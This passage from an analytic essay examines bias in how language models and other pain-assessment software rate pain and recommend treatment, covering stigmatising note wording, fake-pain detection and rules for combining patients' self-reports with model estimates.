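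The effect of a patient's sex depends on the outcome measured. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), the same two researchers found that swapping a patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of urgency ratings, depending on the model. Random variation could explain some of those changes, but not why DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted women towards lower urgency about twice as often as men. For pain treatment, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, reports that Qwen suggested women needed less medication. The later Qwen models in the 2026 test showed no significant difference.

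Sample size and the choice of groups are enough to explain why the two studies disagree, although differences between models may also contribute. Researchers could separate these causes by adding patients' housing and income to the 40 hospital cases and running them on the ten models that Omar and colleagues used. The evidence against large racial gaps in how models rate pain is fairly good, but the evidence on homelessness and income depends mainly on one study.

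### Why more medicine can also be an error

The extra opioid recommendations that Omar and colleagues found could be harmful, or they could mean that the models were under-treating everyone else. Suppose a model recommends an opioid for a homeless man with a broken wrist, but only ibuprofen when the notes leave out his housing. If ibuprofen would have been enough, the first recommendation exposes him to drowsiness and a risk of dependence for no benefit. If the fracture needs an opioid, the second leaves him under-treated.

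The cases have no agreed correct treatment, so the test can't show which answer is wrong. The control version is only a baseline. Omar and colleagues argue that the models overprescribe opioids to cancer patients, since about 46–49% of newly diagnosed patients receive them within two years. But that figure includes people with little pain, while everyone in the test cases had acute pain, averaging 6.4 out of 10.

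Different treatment may occasionally be right, too. A doctor might reasonably hesitate to give a bottle of tablets to someone who sleeps in a shelter, where others could steal them. That reason doesn't apply on a hospital ward, where a nurse gives each dose.

A model can treat all groups equally and still recommend the wrong dose. On the Q-Pain cases, the small model Llama 3.2 recommended the high opioid dose for the white male patient in 93% of answers, and Gemma 3 did so in 6%. Each model treated the other groups almost the same way, so both would pass an identity-swap test, but they can't both be right about the dose. The Q-Pain reference answer is of limited help because it is to offer the opioid at the low dose in all 50 cases. A model that never refused anyone an opioid would look good on this measure. A better set would include some cases in which an opioid is a mistake, and several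 clinicians would agree in advance on the range of acceptable treatments for each case.

The same model can recommend different doses depending on how it is run. When Young and Matthews ran a less compressed copy of Gemma 3 through a commercial service, the share of high-dose recommendations rose by about 25 percentage points. The software and prompt format also differed, so the cause is unclear, but a hospital can't assume that published test results apply to its own installation.

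### Doubtful wording in clinical notes

All these tests change who the patient is, but a doctor's notes can also cast doubt on what the patient says. *Beyond Words*, an article on teaching medical students to write notes, compares a patient who comes in "with 10/10 pain" to one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The second wording makes it sound as if the doctor doesn't quite believe him.

*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of several types of hospital note. In *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, an analysis of 93,107 notes from a US public hospital system, this language was most common in notes about patients who had several illnesses, were homeless, or had a drug or alcohol problem. An identity-swap test misses this difference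 because it gives a homeless patient the same notes as everyone else.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested how wording affects nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote neutral notes for patients with sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a condition that causes widespread pain). They then replaced up to 21 phrases with ones that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'".

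For sickle cell disease, the models chose between four injections, ranging from the non-opioid ketorolac to 4 mg of the strong opioid hydromorphone. The weakest scored 0, the middle two 50 and the strongest 100. For the other conditions, the options included scans, referrals and help with workplace adjustments.

All nine models recommended less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence produced a significant change, and more sentences produced a larger one. Expressions of doubt reduced the recommended treatment more than blame or insults did. The wording had a much greater effect than the patient's name, age, sex or race, which Huang and colleagues also varied. Recommendations changed most for fibromyalgia, perhaps because no test can confirm it, and least for sickle cell disease.

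Huang and colleagues say they changed only the wording, not the objective facts, but some of their examples change both. One patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral version and "frequently overuses" it in the other. Another patient's movement is "limited by discomfort" in one version and shows "poor effort" in the other. A careful doctor might treat these patients differently without being prejudiced. The phrase about a pain of 10 is a fairer comparison because only the doctor's tone changes, but the published results don't show its effect separately.

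The study also doesn't show whether the models would have rated the patients' pain lower, because Huang and colleagues never asked them to rate it. The closest question was how likely the patient was to exaggerate discomfort. The researchers combined it with nine others, on topics such as empathy and respect, into one attitude score, which fell for every model and condition.

### Prompts meant to reduce bias

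Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Letting the model reason at length before answering reduced the effect of the stigmatising wording but did not remove it, and helped less as the phrases accumulated. Asking the model to rewrite the notes in neutral language first helped less than extra reasoning.

It may be better to fix stigmatizing wording before it enters the record. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* suggests that language models could help reduce stigma and teach clinicians about the effect of their words. A doctor who has just written "poor effort" may know whether the patient was in too much pain to move, which software that rewrites the note later can't determine.

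Extra reasoning also affects how a model treats patients overall. When Young and Matthews turned on reasoning in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model rated pain in the Q-Pain cases almost 0.4 points higher on average, yet offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. A hospital that used reasoning to reduce bias would need to check that reasoning did not also leave more patients under-treated.

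Omar and colleagues suggest making models justify strong opioids for moderate pain, and flagging answers in which the risk rating doesn't match the planned follow-up. They have not tested either idea. The first could backfire, since a model that has to justify giving an opioid but not refusing one may refuse more often.

### Testing whether a model discounts a stated score

The evidence so far suggests that a model may repeat a patient's pain score without acting on it. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included a line such as "Rates pain 9/10" in each case. Two of the four models returned the stated number every time, and the others did so in 83% and 61% of answers. Omar and colleagues' cases also stated a score, which probably explains why the models' pain estimates barely differed between groups even though their treatment choices did.

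Young and Matthews removed the pain scores from their main test and described behaviour instead, such as guarding a leg or moaning when moved. This was a sensible way to measure bias in the models' own judgement, and it made the cases more like those of patients who can't report pain. But as a result, no study described here has measured whether wording that expresses doubt makes a model's estimate fall below a stated score.

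An experiment to find out could be simple. Researchers would take 50 cases and give each a stated pain of 4, 6 or 8. Each would come in three wordings: the patient "has", "reports" or "claims to have" that much pain. Nothing else in the notes would change, which avoids the problem with "poor effort". With ten repeats to measure random variation, each model would give 50 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 4,500 answers. The researchers would ask for a pain estimate and a treatment in separate runs, so that one answer couldn't influence the other. They could then compare "claims to have" with "has":

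| Pain estimate | Treatment | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The wording has no detectable effect |
| Lower | Weaker | The model discounts the patient's report |
| Lower | Same | The model discounts the report, but treatment does not suffer |
| Same | Weaker | The model repeats the score but gives it less weight in treatment |

A test that recorded only pain estimates would miss the last result. Researchers could add homelessness and race to the test to see whether doubt harms some patients more than others. They could also have clinicians set acceptable treatments beforehand to show whether weaker treatment was worse. Cost is no obstacle, since Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services.

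A second set of cases could cover patients who can't speak for themselves. A daughter might say that her father, who has severe dementia, cries out whenever staff turn him in bed. In the doubtful version, she would "claim" that he does. If the model recommended less pain relief in that version, he would lose treatment because of doubts about his daughter's report.

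## What the cases show about believing the patient

All the software in this table affects, or could affect, whether someone gets pain relief. Little of it was trained on patients' own reports of pain.

| Software | What it predicts | Source of the label | Can the patient report pain? | Groups it is known to serve worse | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial models (shoulder videos) | Pain-related facial movement | Trained coders | Yes in the videos, often not in the intended use | Men in one test; older and Black people in a test of face detection | Mostly research so far |
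| PainChek | Pain category, none to severe | Cut-offs matched to the Abbey scale | Usually not, though some residents can | People who cannot fully move their faces | Whether carers treat or reassess |
| Voice and cry models | Pain level | Adults' self-reports, nurses' scores for newborns | Adults yes, newborns no | Unknown | Research only |
| Knee X-ray model | Pain score | Self-reports | Yes | Black patients, if the training data leave them out | Eligibility for surgery, in a simulation |
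| Opioid risk scores | Overdose or addiction | Deaths and diagnoses | Usually | Disabled people and people in severe pain | Whether doctors prescribe and pharmacists dispense opioids |
| Language models | Pain score and treatment | None specific to pain | Often, in the notes | Patients whose notes contain doubtful or insulting wording | Choice of treatment, in tests |

PainChek and the opioid risk scores are part of routine care, but neither was trained on self-reports. The knee model was trained on them, but no hospital appears to use it. The column on groups is short partly because few researchers have studied group differences. Taati and colleagues note that datasets of pain expressions include too few older adults, the people the software is mainly for.

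The argument below applies to people who can report their pain, even if only on a good day or in answer to a simple question. It does not settle what to do for a newborn or a resident with advanced dementia, who gives no self-report that could conflict with a model's assessment.

### The argument for deference

Deference means acting on the patient's self-report when a model's estimate disagrees with it. Override means acting on the estimate instead. The case for deference has four premises:

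1. Pain is an experience, and the person who has it has access to it that others lack.
2. The only justification for trusting a model's estimate is that it matches self-reports, or weaker stand-ins for them such as facial movements.
3. Disbelief falls hardest on groups whom clinicians already doubt.
4. Wrongly withholding relief usually does more harm than wrongly giving it.

Premises 1 and 2 are about which source is more likely to be right, and premises 3 and 4 are about the consequences of getting it wrong. Someone could accept that self-reports are the best evidence of pain and still want to override them when believing a false one would be dangerous.

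### How well patients know their own pain

Nurses often learn a very strong version of premise 1. Margo McCaffery, who campaigned for self-reported scores as the basis of pain care, defined pain as "whatever the experiencing person says it is". Djordjevic and Saab (2024), in *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*, reject this view because it makes pain private, something only the sufferer can know or describe. They argue that if pain were private, patients could not communicate it, and they plainly do. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they trace the meaning of "pain" to its role in human life, where people show pain and others respond.

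They also compare pain with depression. A psychiatrist can correct a patient who sincerely believes she is depressed, because the diagnosis also depends on signs such as weight loss and disturbed sleep. On McCaffery's view, nobody can correct a report of pain. But the comparison gives doctors less room to correct patients than it seems to. "I have depression" is a diagnosis, like "I have a slipped disc", and a doctor may know better than the patient in both cases. "I feel miserable" and "my back hurts" describe experiences. A normal weight is no evidence that a patient doesn't feel miserable, and a clean scan is poor evidence that her back doesn't hurt.

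Deferring to patients requires only that they have better access to their pain than anyone else has, not that they be infallible. The harder problem is that a patient who knows her pain well can still report it badly. Her number depends on how she uses the scale, and may also depend on her mood and who is asking. *Pain Expressions in Dementia* says that nonverbal expressions are less likely than self-reports to be influenced by the demands of a situation or by deliberate thought. Fang and colleagues similarly consider signals such as heart rate and skin conductance more reliable than facial expressions because people cannot control them. For example, a man who fears losing his disability payments could say 9 instead of 6, but he would find it harder to change how much he sweats.

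A signal that is hard to fake can still be a poor measure of pain. Fear makes people sweat, as pain does, and a man whose income depends on the result has reason to be afraid. Jan Vollert, a pain researcher, compares such tests to lie detectors in *Pain shouldn't be judged with a lie detector test* (The Conversation, 2026). Researchers develop the tests on curious volunteers with nothing to lose, but the patients who would take them have faced years of disbelief and are under great stress.

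Mood is also a weaker reason to doubt a patient's report than it seems. If low mood makes a patient's back hurt more, a higher pain rating is correct. If mood changes only the rating, a nurse can often find out by asking what the patient could do yesterday and how she slept. If a patient may be answering to please a relative, the nurse can ask again in private.

### Whether a model can be more accurate than its labels

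A model trained on self-reports can be more accurate than the reports themselves, though Premise 2 seems to imply otherwise. Suppose a thousand people with identical knees report their pain, some a little too high and some a little too low. These random errors mostly cancel out in the average, so a model that learns the average could estimate a patient's real pain more accurately than she reports it.

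The difficulty is that averaging also removes real differences between people whose X-rays look alike. Figures from the knee study allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Reported pain had a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Hill and colleagues' rule that a change must reach 20 points to clearly exceed measurement error implies, by the usual statistical convention, a typical error of about 7.2 points in a single report. The model explained 16% of the variation in reports:

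- Total variation in reports: 16.2² ≈ 262
- Variation from random error: 7.2² ≈ 52
- Variation from lasting differences between people: 262 − 52 = 210
- Variation the model explains: 0.16 × 262 ≈ 42
- Lasting differences the model misses: 210 − 42 = 168, or a typical error of √168 ≈ 13 points

On these assumptions, the model is off by about 13 points and the patient by about 7. To match the patient, the model would have to explain about 60% of the variation in reports.

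This calculation treats every lasting difference between people as a difference in pain, but some people may habitually choose higher answers than others with the same pain. If these habits varied between people with a standard deviation of about 8 points, the patient's report and the model's estimate would be equally accurate. Nobody knows how much they actually vary. The knee questionnaire may be less affected by these habits than a single 0-to-10 rating, because it asks about particular activities. A doctor can also compare a patient's score with that patient's earlier scores, since a habit that affects both largely cancels out.

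Averaging can't correct errors that most people in a group share. If older patients tend to understate their pain, a model trained on their reports will learn to understate it too.

Brain-scan measures of pain also depend on self-reports. In *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) scanned two patients over more than half a year and built a separate model for each. They judged each model by how well it tracked the patient's own ratings. For the first patient, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, so even the best left more than 60% of the variation unexplained. In *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026) consider brain imaging valuable for studying how pain works but insist that "the gold standard of measuring pain will always be the self-report".

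So Premise 2 holds, but it supports deferring to the patient's report only while models remain as inaccurate as they are now. For patients who cannot report their pain, it mainly shows how little anyone knows about a model's accuracy.

### Telling faked pain from real pain

Some reports are false, and software that could identify them would be a good reason to limit deference. The best-known evidence is a 2014 study by Marian Bartlett, Gwen Littlewort, Mark Frank and Kang Lee, who filmed people who either had a limb in ice water or were pretending to be in pain. According to the University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014), the 205 observers in two experiments did no better than chance without training and reached only 55% accuracy with it. Software that tracked facial movements reached 85%. The best clue was that fakers opened their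 mouths too regularly.

*Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain* (Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee, 2009) describes an earlier experiment of the same kind in more detail. Twenty-six students held a forearm in water for a minute at a time. The water was mild the first two times, and the second time the students tried to convince an imaginary expert that they were in pain. The third time, it was close to freezing. One program measured 20 facial movements throughout each video, and a second learned to distinguish real from faked pain in students whose videos were not used to train it.

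The software scored 88%, compared with 49% for 170 undergraduates, but its task was easier. The undergraduates judged one video at a time, while the software's score is for picking the video of real pain out of a pair. If its outputs for real and faked pain follow bell curves of equal width, 88% on pairs corresponds to about 80% on single videos, which is still far better than the undergraduates' score.

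Later programs score higher. Serraoui, Granger and colleagues (2023), in *Pain Analysis using Adaptive Hierarchical Spatiotemporal Dynamic Imaging*, compressed each video into a single image that captures movement and reached 94.0%, about 9 points above the previous best. *Learning to detect genuine versus posed pain from facial expressions* describes a method that magnifies subtle changes in the face. Both papers offer new techniques for the same laboratory problem, and neither tests whether the 2014 result holds for patients. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang (2026), in *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, found that most studies of facial pain detection trained and tested their models on the same dataset.

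*Analyzing facial action units in children to differentiate genuine and fake pain* (Alkhouli, Al-Nerabieah and Dashash, 2023) came closer to ordinary care by studying 300 Syrian children who had a dental injection. But here too the children faked their expressions on request, mimicking what they had just felt.

Human observers are no more reliable. In *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)*, people judged 63% of posed expressions to be real, compared with 56–57% of spontaneous ones. They may do better when they aren't asked to detect faking. In *Unveiling the Truth in Pain* (Zanelli, Lui and colleagues, 2025), 24 women rated videos of real and faked pain without being asked which were genuine. They rated the faked expressions as more intense but thought the people with genuine expressions were in more pain.

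The researchers in these experiments knew who was faking because they had given the instructions. A hospital has no such record, so it could not check whether its software was right. Littlewort and colleagues also left out a second group of students who had felt the ice water before faking, because remembering pain is a different task from imagining it. A patient who exaggerates an old back injury is more like the students they left out.

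The experiments also equate a posed expression with the absence of pain. A patient with a pain of 6 may have been sent home by her last doctor and grimace deliberately so that the next one takes her seriously. Software could correctly detect that her grimace was posed, but a doctor who concluded that she was not in pain would be wrong. In IASP's *Decoding Fake Pain*, Katja Wiech worries that such a system would also misclassify people who express real pain in an unusual way.

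Even if the 85% figure held in a clinic, for fakers and genuine patients alike, the number of false accusations would depend on how common faking is. These are the results for 1,000 patients:

| Share faking | Fakers flagged | Genuine patients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43 of 50 | 143 of 950 | 23% |
| 10% | 85 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 39% |
| 31% | 264 of 310 | 104 of 690 | 72% |

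The 31% comes from an older survey of malingering in chronic pain. Smith, Monaci and van den Broek (2025) cite it in *Noncredible Complaints and Symptom Validity in Patients With Chronic Pain*, along with an estimate of 20–50% in legal cases. Their own study suggests caution about such figures. They gave 75 patients with chronic pain a questionnaire that included implausible symptoms, and about a third reported enough implausible physical complaints for the researchers to class their answers as "likely noncredible". But patients in worse pain were more likely to give such answers. Patients claiming benefits or involved in litigation also gave them more often, but the difference was not significant once the researchers allowed for pain severity. Smith and colleagues conclude that these answers may not be deliberate exaggeration.

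Ordinary pain software could favour people who fake pain. Littlewort and colleagues cite a study of back pain in which faked expressions included more brow lowering and cheek raising than real ones, and both movements raise the PSPI score. A hospital that used the PSPI to check self-reports might therefore believe someone faking pain over a patient who was really in pain.

### Who would lose if estimates overrode reports

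Vollert writes that women, people of colour, poorer people and the less educated are less likely to be believed about pain and more likely to have chronic pain. Software can make this worse when its data leave these groups out. Jumreornvong, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Artificial Intelligence Application in Pain Medicine*, point to the low proportion of women in clinical trials and gaps in the medical records of people with low incomes.

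However, the models don't always err against the groups that clinicians doubt. The shoulder-video models missed pain more often in men, and several language models recommended opioids slightly more often for Black homeless patients than for patients whose identity was not given. A defender of override could argue that a model less biased than the doctor would help the patients the doctor disbelieves. The knee study supports this, since its model accounted for much more of Black patients' pain than radiologists' grades did.

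But that benefit comes from using the model to support a patient's report. Using it to override reports would hurt the same patients, because it leaves the 6.1-point gap unexplained. Suppose a clinic dismisses any report that is at least 20 points worse than the model's estimate. If the differences between reports and estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14.8 points, centred on 6.1 for Black patients and zero for other patients, the clinic would dismiss about 17% of Black patients' reports and 9% of other patients' reports, even if nobody there was prejudiced.

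Premise 3 is therefore true of clinicians and some software, but a hospital would have to test it for each system. An estimate that can only strengthen a patient's case carries less risk, provided that doctors don't start to require it before they believe a patient.

### When giving relief does more harm

Opioids are the main reason to doubt premise 4. A doctor who wrongly refuses an opioid today can prescribe one tomorrow, but a fatal overdose is irreversible. Other people may also be at risk, since Smith and colleagues mention that some people seek opioids to resell.

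This is a good argument for caution with opioids but a poor one for distrusting reports of pain, because overdose risk and pain are separate. A low pain estimate based on a patient's face or knee X-ray doesn't identify which patients are likely to overdose.

Believing a patient also doesn't commit the doctor to prescribing an opioid. After an operation, the doctor might combine several milder drugs or numb a nerve. For arthritis, exercise and an anti-inflammatory gel may be enough. For most of these treatments, it is worse to leave somebody in severe pain than to treat somebody who turns out to need less. That can change with a high dose of opioids, particularly if the patient also takes sedatives. In that case, premise 4 may not hold, and the doctor has a reason to refuse the drug even if they believe the patient.

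The same reasoning applies to someone who cannot speak. If a resident with dementia groans whenever staff turn her, a trial of paracetamol risks little even if the groan has another cause. A strong opioid could make her drowsy and more likely to fall, so staff need better evidence before giving one.

### Patients who say less than they feel

Deferring to a patient's report can itself lead to under-treatment when the patient reports too little pain. Bornemann-Cimenti (2026), in *Inaudible and invisible*, describes patients who have learnt over repeated consultations that describing their suffering in full invites scepticism, and who start to disclose less. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this "testimonial smothering". A doctor who accepts such a patient's pain score of four without question is relying on a number that earlier doctors' scepticism helped to lower.

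A high estimate, like a strained voice, could prompt a nurse to ask again, but software may also miss stoical patients. Zanelli and colleagues note that people who suppress their reaction to pain show only traces of it on their faces, so a facial model would probably give these patients a low score too. Clinicians can ask better questions without seeing a sign of pain. Bornemann-Cimenti reports an argument by De Souza Campos and De Luca-Noronha that even clinicians who believe everything a patient says can wrong that patient through "inquisitive inertia", a reluctance to ask the questions that would bring out a fuller account.

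If a nurse has asked the patient what the pain stops him doing and explained that treatment is available, and he still says "four", his answer should stand. He may prefer some pain to feeling drowsy. Treating him for the "seven" that a model estimated would disregard his wishes, and whether he is under-treated depends partly on those wishes.

Deferring to a patient's report has to mean acting on it as well as believing it. Bornemann-Cimenti also cites Wiggleton-Little, who argues that some dismissals of pain come from a lack of motivation to help rather than a lack of belief. A nurse can write down "8 out of 10", believe it and still do nothing for two hours.

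### Self-trust, humility and the complexity of pain

Katz, Graham and Buchman identify a harm that the four premises leave out. Overriding a patient's report may damage her self-trust, her confidence in her own ability to judge something. A test that confirms her pain may strengthen that confidence, but one that contradicts her may make her doubt her own experience, and she might well report less at her next appointment. Katz and colleagues also worry that the tools could make clinicians too confident in their own expertise.

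Their remedy is epistemic humility, the habit of questioning what one knows and looking for gaps in it. They want medical and engineering students to learn it largely by watching mentors who practise it, and they doubt that a single ethics course would achieve much. They accept that most clinicians would already call themselves humble. Humility could usefully lead a doctor to ask why a patient's 8 and a model's 3 differ, but it does not help the doctor decide which number to act on if the reason remains unclear.

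*AI and the Complexity of Pain* (Naeem, 2025) starts from the different ways people experience and show pain. Automated tools rely on a few behavioural and physiological signs and on datasets that lack diversity, so they could deepen the injustices that people in pain already face. Naeem recommends more diverse data, understandable algorithms, openness about both, and room for continual improvement.

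The knee study supports the first recommendation, because including Black patients' reports roughly doubled how much of the racial gap the model explained. Explanations are less certain to help. PSPI is a sum that anyone can check by hand, yet it still gives a low score to a patient whose face stays still. But she could at least point out why the score was wrong, which she could not do with an opaque model.

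Other researchers want to add biological measures to self-reports. Djordjevic and Saab would keep the self-report as the "ground truth" and supplement it with physiological signs. Lee and Woo (2026) hope to combine neural, behavioural and experiential information. McGill University's *Study helps explain why chronic pain is often discounted* reports that combining biological data with information about mental health, sleep and stress gave a fuller picture of chronic pain.

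This position is compatible with deferring to the patient if the added measure is used to answer a question that the patient can't. Prasad Shirvalkar, a pain specialist quoted by UCSF (2023), wants "objective biomarkers of a subjective experience" to target treatment to each person. A patient knows that her back hurts but not which nerve or brain circuit to treat. This reasoning doesn't support using the biomarker to decide how much her back hurts, because researchers would have validated it against reports like hers.

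### Courts, insurers and employers

The pressure to override self-reports may be greatest outside medicine. Vollert describes the case of Carl Koch, who sued his employer in 2006 after burns at work left him with chronic pain. The employer accused him of malingering, and a neuroscientist testified that the pain was visible on a brain scan. Koch settled for more than ten times the original offer. The scan helped him, but if judges accept such evidence, an employer could use a normal-looking scan to dispute another claimant's pain.

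Researchers have proposed even wider uses. Mueller's *Computers See Through Faked Expressions of Pain Better Than People* reports Bartlett's suggestion that the 2014 software might detect deception in homeland security, job screening and law. *Automated Pain Recognition for Non-clinical Applications* (Loh, Romele and colleagues, 2025) examines objectivity, habits and epistemic injustice in uses outside the clinic. Sascha Gruss, a co-author, had earlier helped develop a pain-recognition system for patients who are not "sufficiently alert and cooperative". Katz and colleagues object to the word "cooperative" because it suggests measuring pain in people who could report it but have not agreed to the measurement.

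An insurer has a legitimate reason to look for false claims, and premise 4 gives less guidance when the decision is about money. The other premises still apply, and mistakes are harder to correct than in medical care. A doctor who doubts a report can examine the patient, try a treatment and ask again next week. A court usually has to decide once, and a claimant who loses may no longer be able to afford to see a doctor.

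## Rules for combining a report with an estimate

Unlike a court, a nurse who has a patient's 8 and a model's 3 can gather more evidence, but she still needs a rule for handling the disagreement. There are five main candidates:

1. Ignore the model whenever the patient can report pain.
2. Average the report and the estimate.
3. Weigh each by how reliable it is.
4. Let the model raise concern about a patient's pain but never lower it.
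5. Treat disagreement as a reason to ask again and examine the patient.

### Ignoring the model or averaging

The first rule, which PainChek Universal already uses, is to reserve the face scan and checklist for patients who can't report reliably. In *Digital Pain Assessment*, a study of the app, every patient could report, so the nurses recorded the patients' numbers. This rule prevents conflicts because no patient gets both scores, but it also means the software can't help a patient who understates their pain. Staff still have to decide who can report reliably.

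Averaging a report with an estimate makes sense when the two are equally accurate and use the same scale, which is rarely true of pain scores. Ascension's *Pain Assessment Tools* (2016), guidance from a US hospital group, warns that a low behavioural score does not mean the pain is mild. If a patient reports 8 and a still face scores 0, the average is 4, which neither score supports.

Even on a shared scale, a plain average can be less accurate than the patient's report alone. By the rough estimate for the knee X-ray model, the model is typically off by 13 points out of 100 and the report by 7. If those errors are independent, a plain average is off by √(7² + 13²) ÷ 2, or about 7.4 points, slightly more than the report. The most accurate weighted average gives the report 78% of the weight and reduces the error to about 6.2 points.

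### A worked example of the reliability rule

The standard mathematical form of the third rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply to odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of the patients on a ward are in severe pain. One patient reports severe pain, and people in severe pain are six times as likely to report it as people who are not.

A model with 65% sensitivity and 75% specificity then returns "no severe pain". It returns this for 35% of people in severe pain and 75% of the others, so the result multiplies the odds of severe pain by 0.35 ÷ 0.75.

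| Step | Calculation | Odds | Chance of severe pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.40 ÷ 0.60 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Patient reports severe pain | 0.67 × 6 | 4 | 80% |
| Model returns "no severe pain" | 4 × 0.35 ÷ 0.75 | 1.87 | 65% |

Whether 65% is high enough to justify treatment depends on how bad each kind of mistake is:

treatment threshold = harm of needless treatment ÷ (harm of needless treatment + harm of a missed case)

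If missing a case is three times as bad as treating somebody needlessly, the nurse should treat when the probability of severe pain is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. This patient's probability is far above that, so the nurse should still treat her. To reverse that decision, the model's result would have to cut the odds from 4 to one-third, a factor of 12. At 75% specificity, the model could miss only 0.75 ÷ 12, or about 6%, of people in severe pain, which means a sensitivity of about 94%.

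The same model matters much more when the patient can't report. If the chance of severe pain starts at 40%, a result of "no severe pain" lowers it to 24%, just below the threshold. The model could therefore determine whether this patient gets a painkiller, even though it should make no difference to the first patient's treatment.

### When the model misses more pain in one group

Suppose the model's 65% sensitivity is an average over all patients, and its sensitivity for one group is only 45%. For a patient in that group who reports severe pain, the calculation becomes 4 × 0.55 ÷ 0.75 = 2.93, or a 75% chance. A hospital that used the average sensitivity would get a 65% chance and wrongly discount the group's reports by 10 percentage points.

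With a threshold of 25%, the patient gets treated either way. But the error could change the decision in two other situations:

- **The patient can't report.** The pooled figure gives 24% and the correct one 33%, so staff would wrongly withhold treatment.
- **The treatment is riskier.** If treating needlessly is twice as bad as missing a case, the threshold is 67%. The pooled figure falls just short of it, while the correct figure exceeds it.

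Hospitals could avoid this by using separate figures for each group, but developers seldom publish them.

### Errors that the report and the model share

The calculation assumes that the model detects severe pain equally well in patients who report it and patients who don't. That may be false, since stoical patients who understate their pain may also keep their faces still.

Suppose that 60% of people in severe pain report it, as do 10% of other people, which keeps the ratio of six to one. The model's overall sensitivity is 65% in both columns below, but in the second column it detects pain mostly in people who also report it.

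| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in patients who report severe pain | 65% | 88% |
| Sensitivity in patients who don't | 65% | 30% |
| Chance of severe pain if only the patient indicates it | 65% | 39% |
| Chance of severe pain if neither indicates it | 12% | 22% |

Shared errors make agreement between the report and the estimate less reassuring. They also make the model's "no" stronger evidence against a patient's report of pain, although the resulting 39% chance of pain is still above the 25% threshold. At the other extreme, a model might just repeat what the patient said, as the audio models tested by Li and colleagues mostly did. A "yes" from such a model adds no information, so the chance of pain stays at 80%, whereas the formula would raise it to 91%.

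Hospitals can't easily correct for this because they would need a measure of pain independent of both the report and the model. The "sensitivity" of a model tested against self-reports is the share of reported pain it detects, and the share of unreported pain it detects could be much lower. The calculation is therefore better for judging how accurate a model would have to be than for making bedside decisions.

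Staff can also create shared errors. In *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting*, one person admitted under-reporting pain because "the doctor knows more than I do". A patient like this might change their answer to match a model's estimate, so nurses should ask for the report before showing the estimate. In a study of Norwegian nursing homes, *Validation of Doloplus-2 among nonverbal nursing home patients*, staff's pain estimates seemed to depend on which painkillers they knew a resident was taking. Software that used the same prescription records could make the same mistakes.

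### Letting the model only raise concern

The fourth rule avoids the most worrying use of a model, which is to give a clinician a reason to disbelieve a patient. The same invented figures show what the rule would do for 1,000 patients, 400 of them in severe pain, if the errors were independent. The last column counts each missed case as three times as bad as a needless treatment.

| Treat if severe pain is indicated by | Cases missed | Needless treatments | Total harm |
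|---|---|---|---|
| The patient (rule 1) | 160 | 60 | 540 |
| Either the patient or the model (rule 4) | 56 | 195 | 363 |
| Both the patient and the model | 244 | 15 | 747 |

The rule in the last row, under which doctors require a machine to confirm a report, does the most harm. The reliability rule with a 25% threshold leads to the same decisions as rule 4. Preventing the model's estimate from lowering concern therefore has no downside in this example, and would have one only if the model's sensitivity rose above about 94%.

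Rule 4 produces more needless treatment. Most of it is avoidable if a nurse responds to a high estimate by checking on the patient rather than giving a drug. Of the 239 patients whom only the model flags, 104 are in severe pain, so talking to these patients again would be worthwhile fairly often. It would be less useful if the model made the same errors as the patients, because the model would then flag fewer of the people who understate their pain.

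### Asking again and examining the patient

Under the fifth rule, nurses would also recheck the 129 patients who reported severe pain that the model did not detect. That makes 368 extra checks per 1,000 patients. A busy ward might start to ignore the prompts, and the 129 patients could reasonably feel that nobody believed them. Nurses can reduce the second problem by starting treatment based on the patient's report and using the examination to find the cause.

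*How incremental video training did not guarantee implementation* describes a similar procedure that a Dutch hospital uses for patients who can't rate their pain. A nurse watches the patient for at least two minutes, once at rest and once during movement or care, and looks for ten behaviours. If two or more are present, the nurse considers possible causes and then gives a separate score from 0 to 10 based on clinical judgement. That score can be 0 if the nurse decides that something other than pain explains the behaviour.

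*Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis layer for pain assessment* proposes a comparable role for language models. The software would show who reported what, where the sources disagree and when the patient last had medication. A clinician would have to examine the patient before acting, and could correct or reject the output. The paper also warns that a fluent summary can make a faulty estimate seem more certain, and that prompts are of little use when no clinician is free to respond. Nobody has yet shown that such a system improves care.

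### How the rules work for different patients

The rules differ most for patients whose reports are unusually low, unclear or suspect.

| Patient | Ignore the model | Average | Weigh by reliability | Only raise concern | Ask again and examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reporter: says 8, model gives 3 | Act on 8 | Act on 5.5 | Stay close to 8 | Act on 8 | Treat, and look for the cause |
| Stoic: says 3, model gives 8 | Act on 3 | Act on 5.5 without asking him | Stay close to 3 | Ask again | Ask again |
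| Delirious: answers keep changing | No usable report | Average an unreliable number | Rely mostly on other evidence | Investigate a high estimate, disregard a low one | Look for causes, ask when the patient is more alert |
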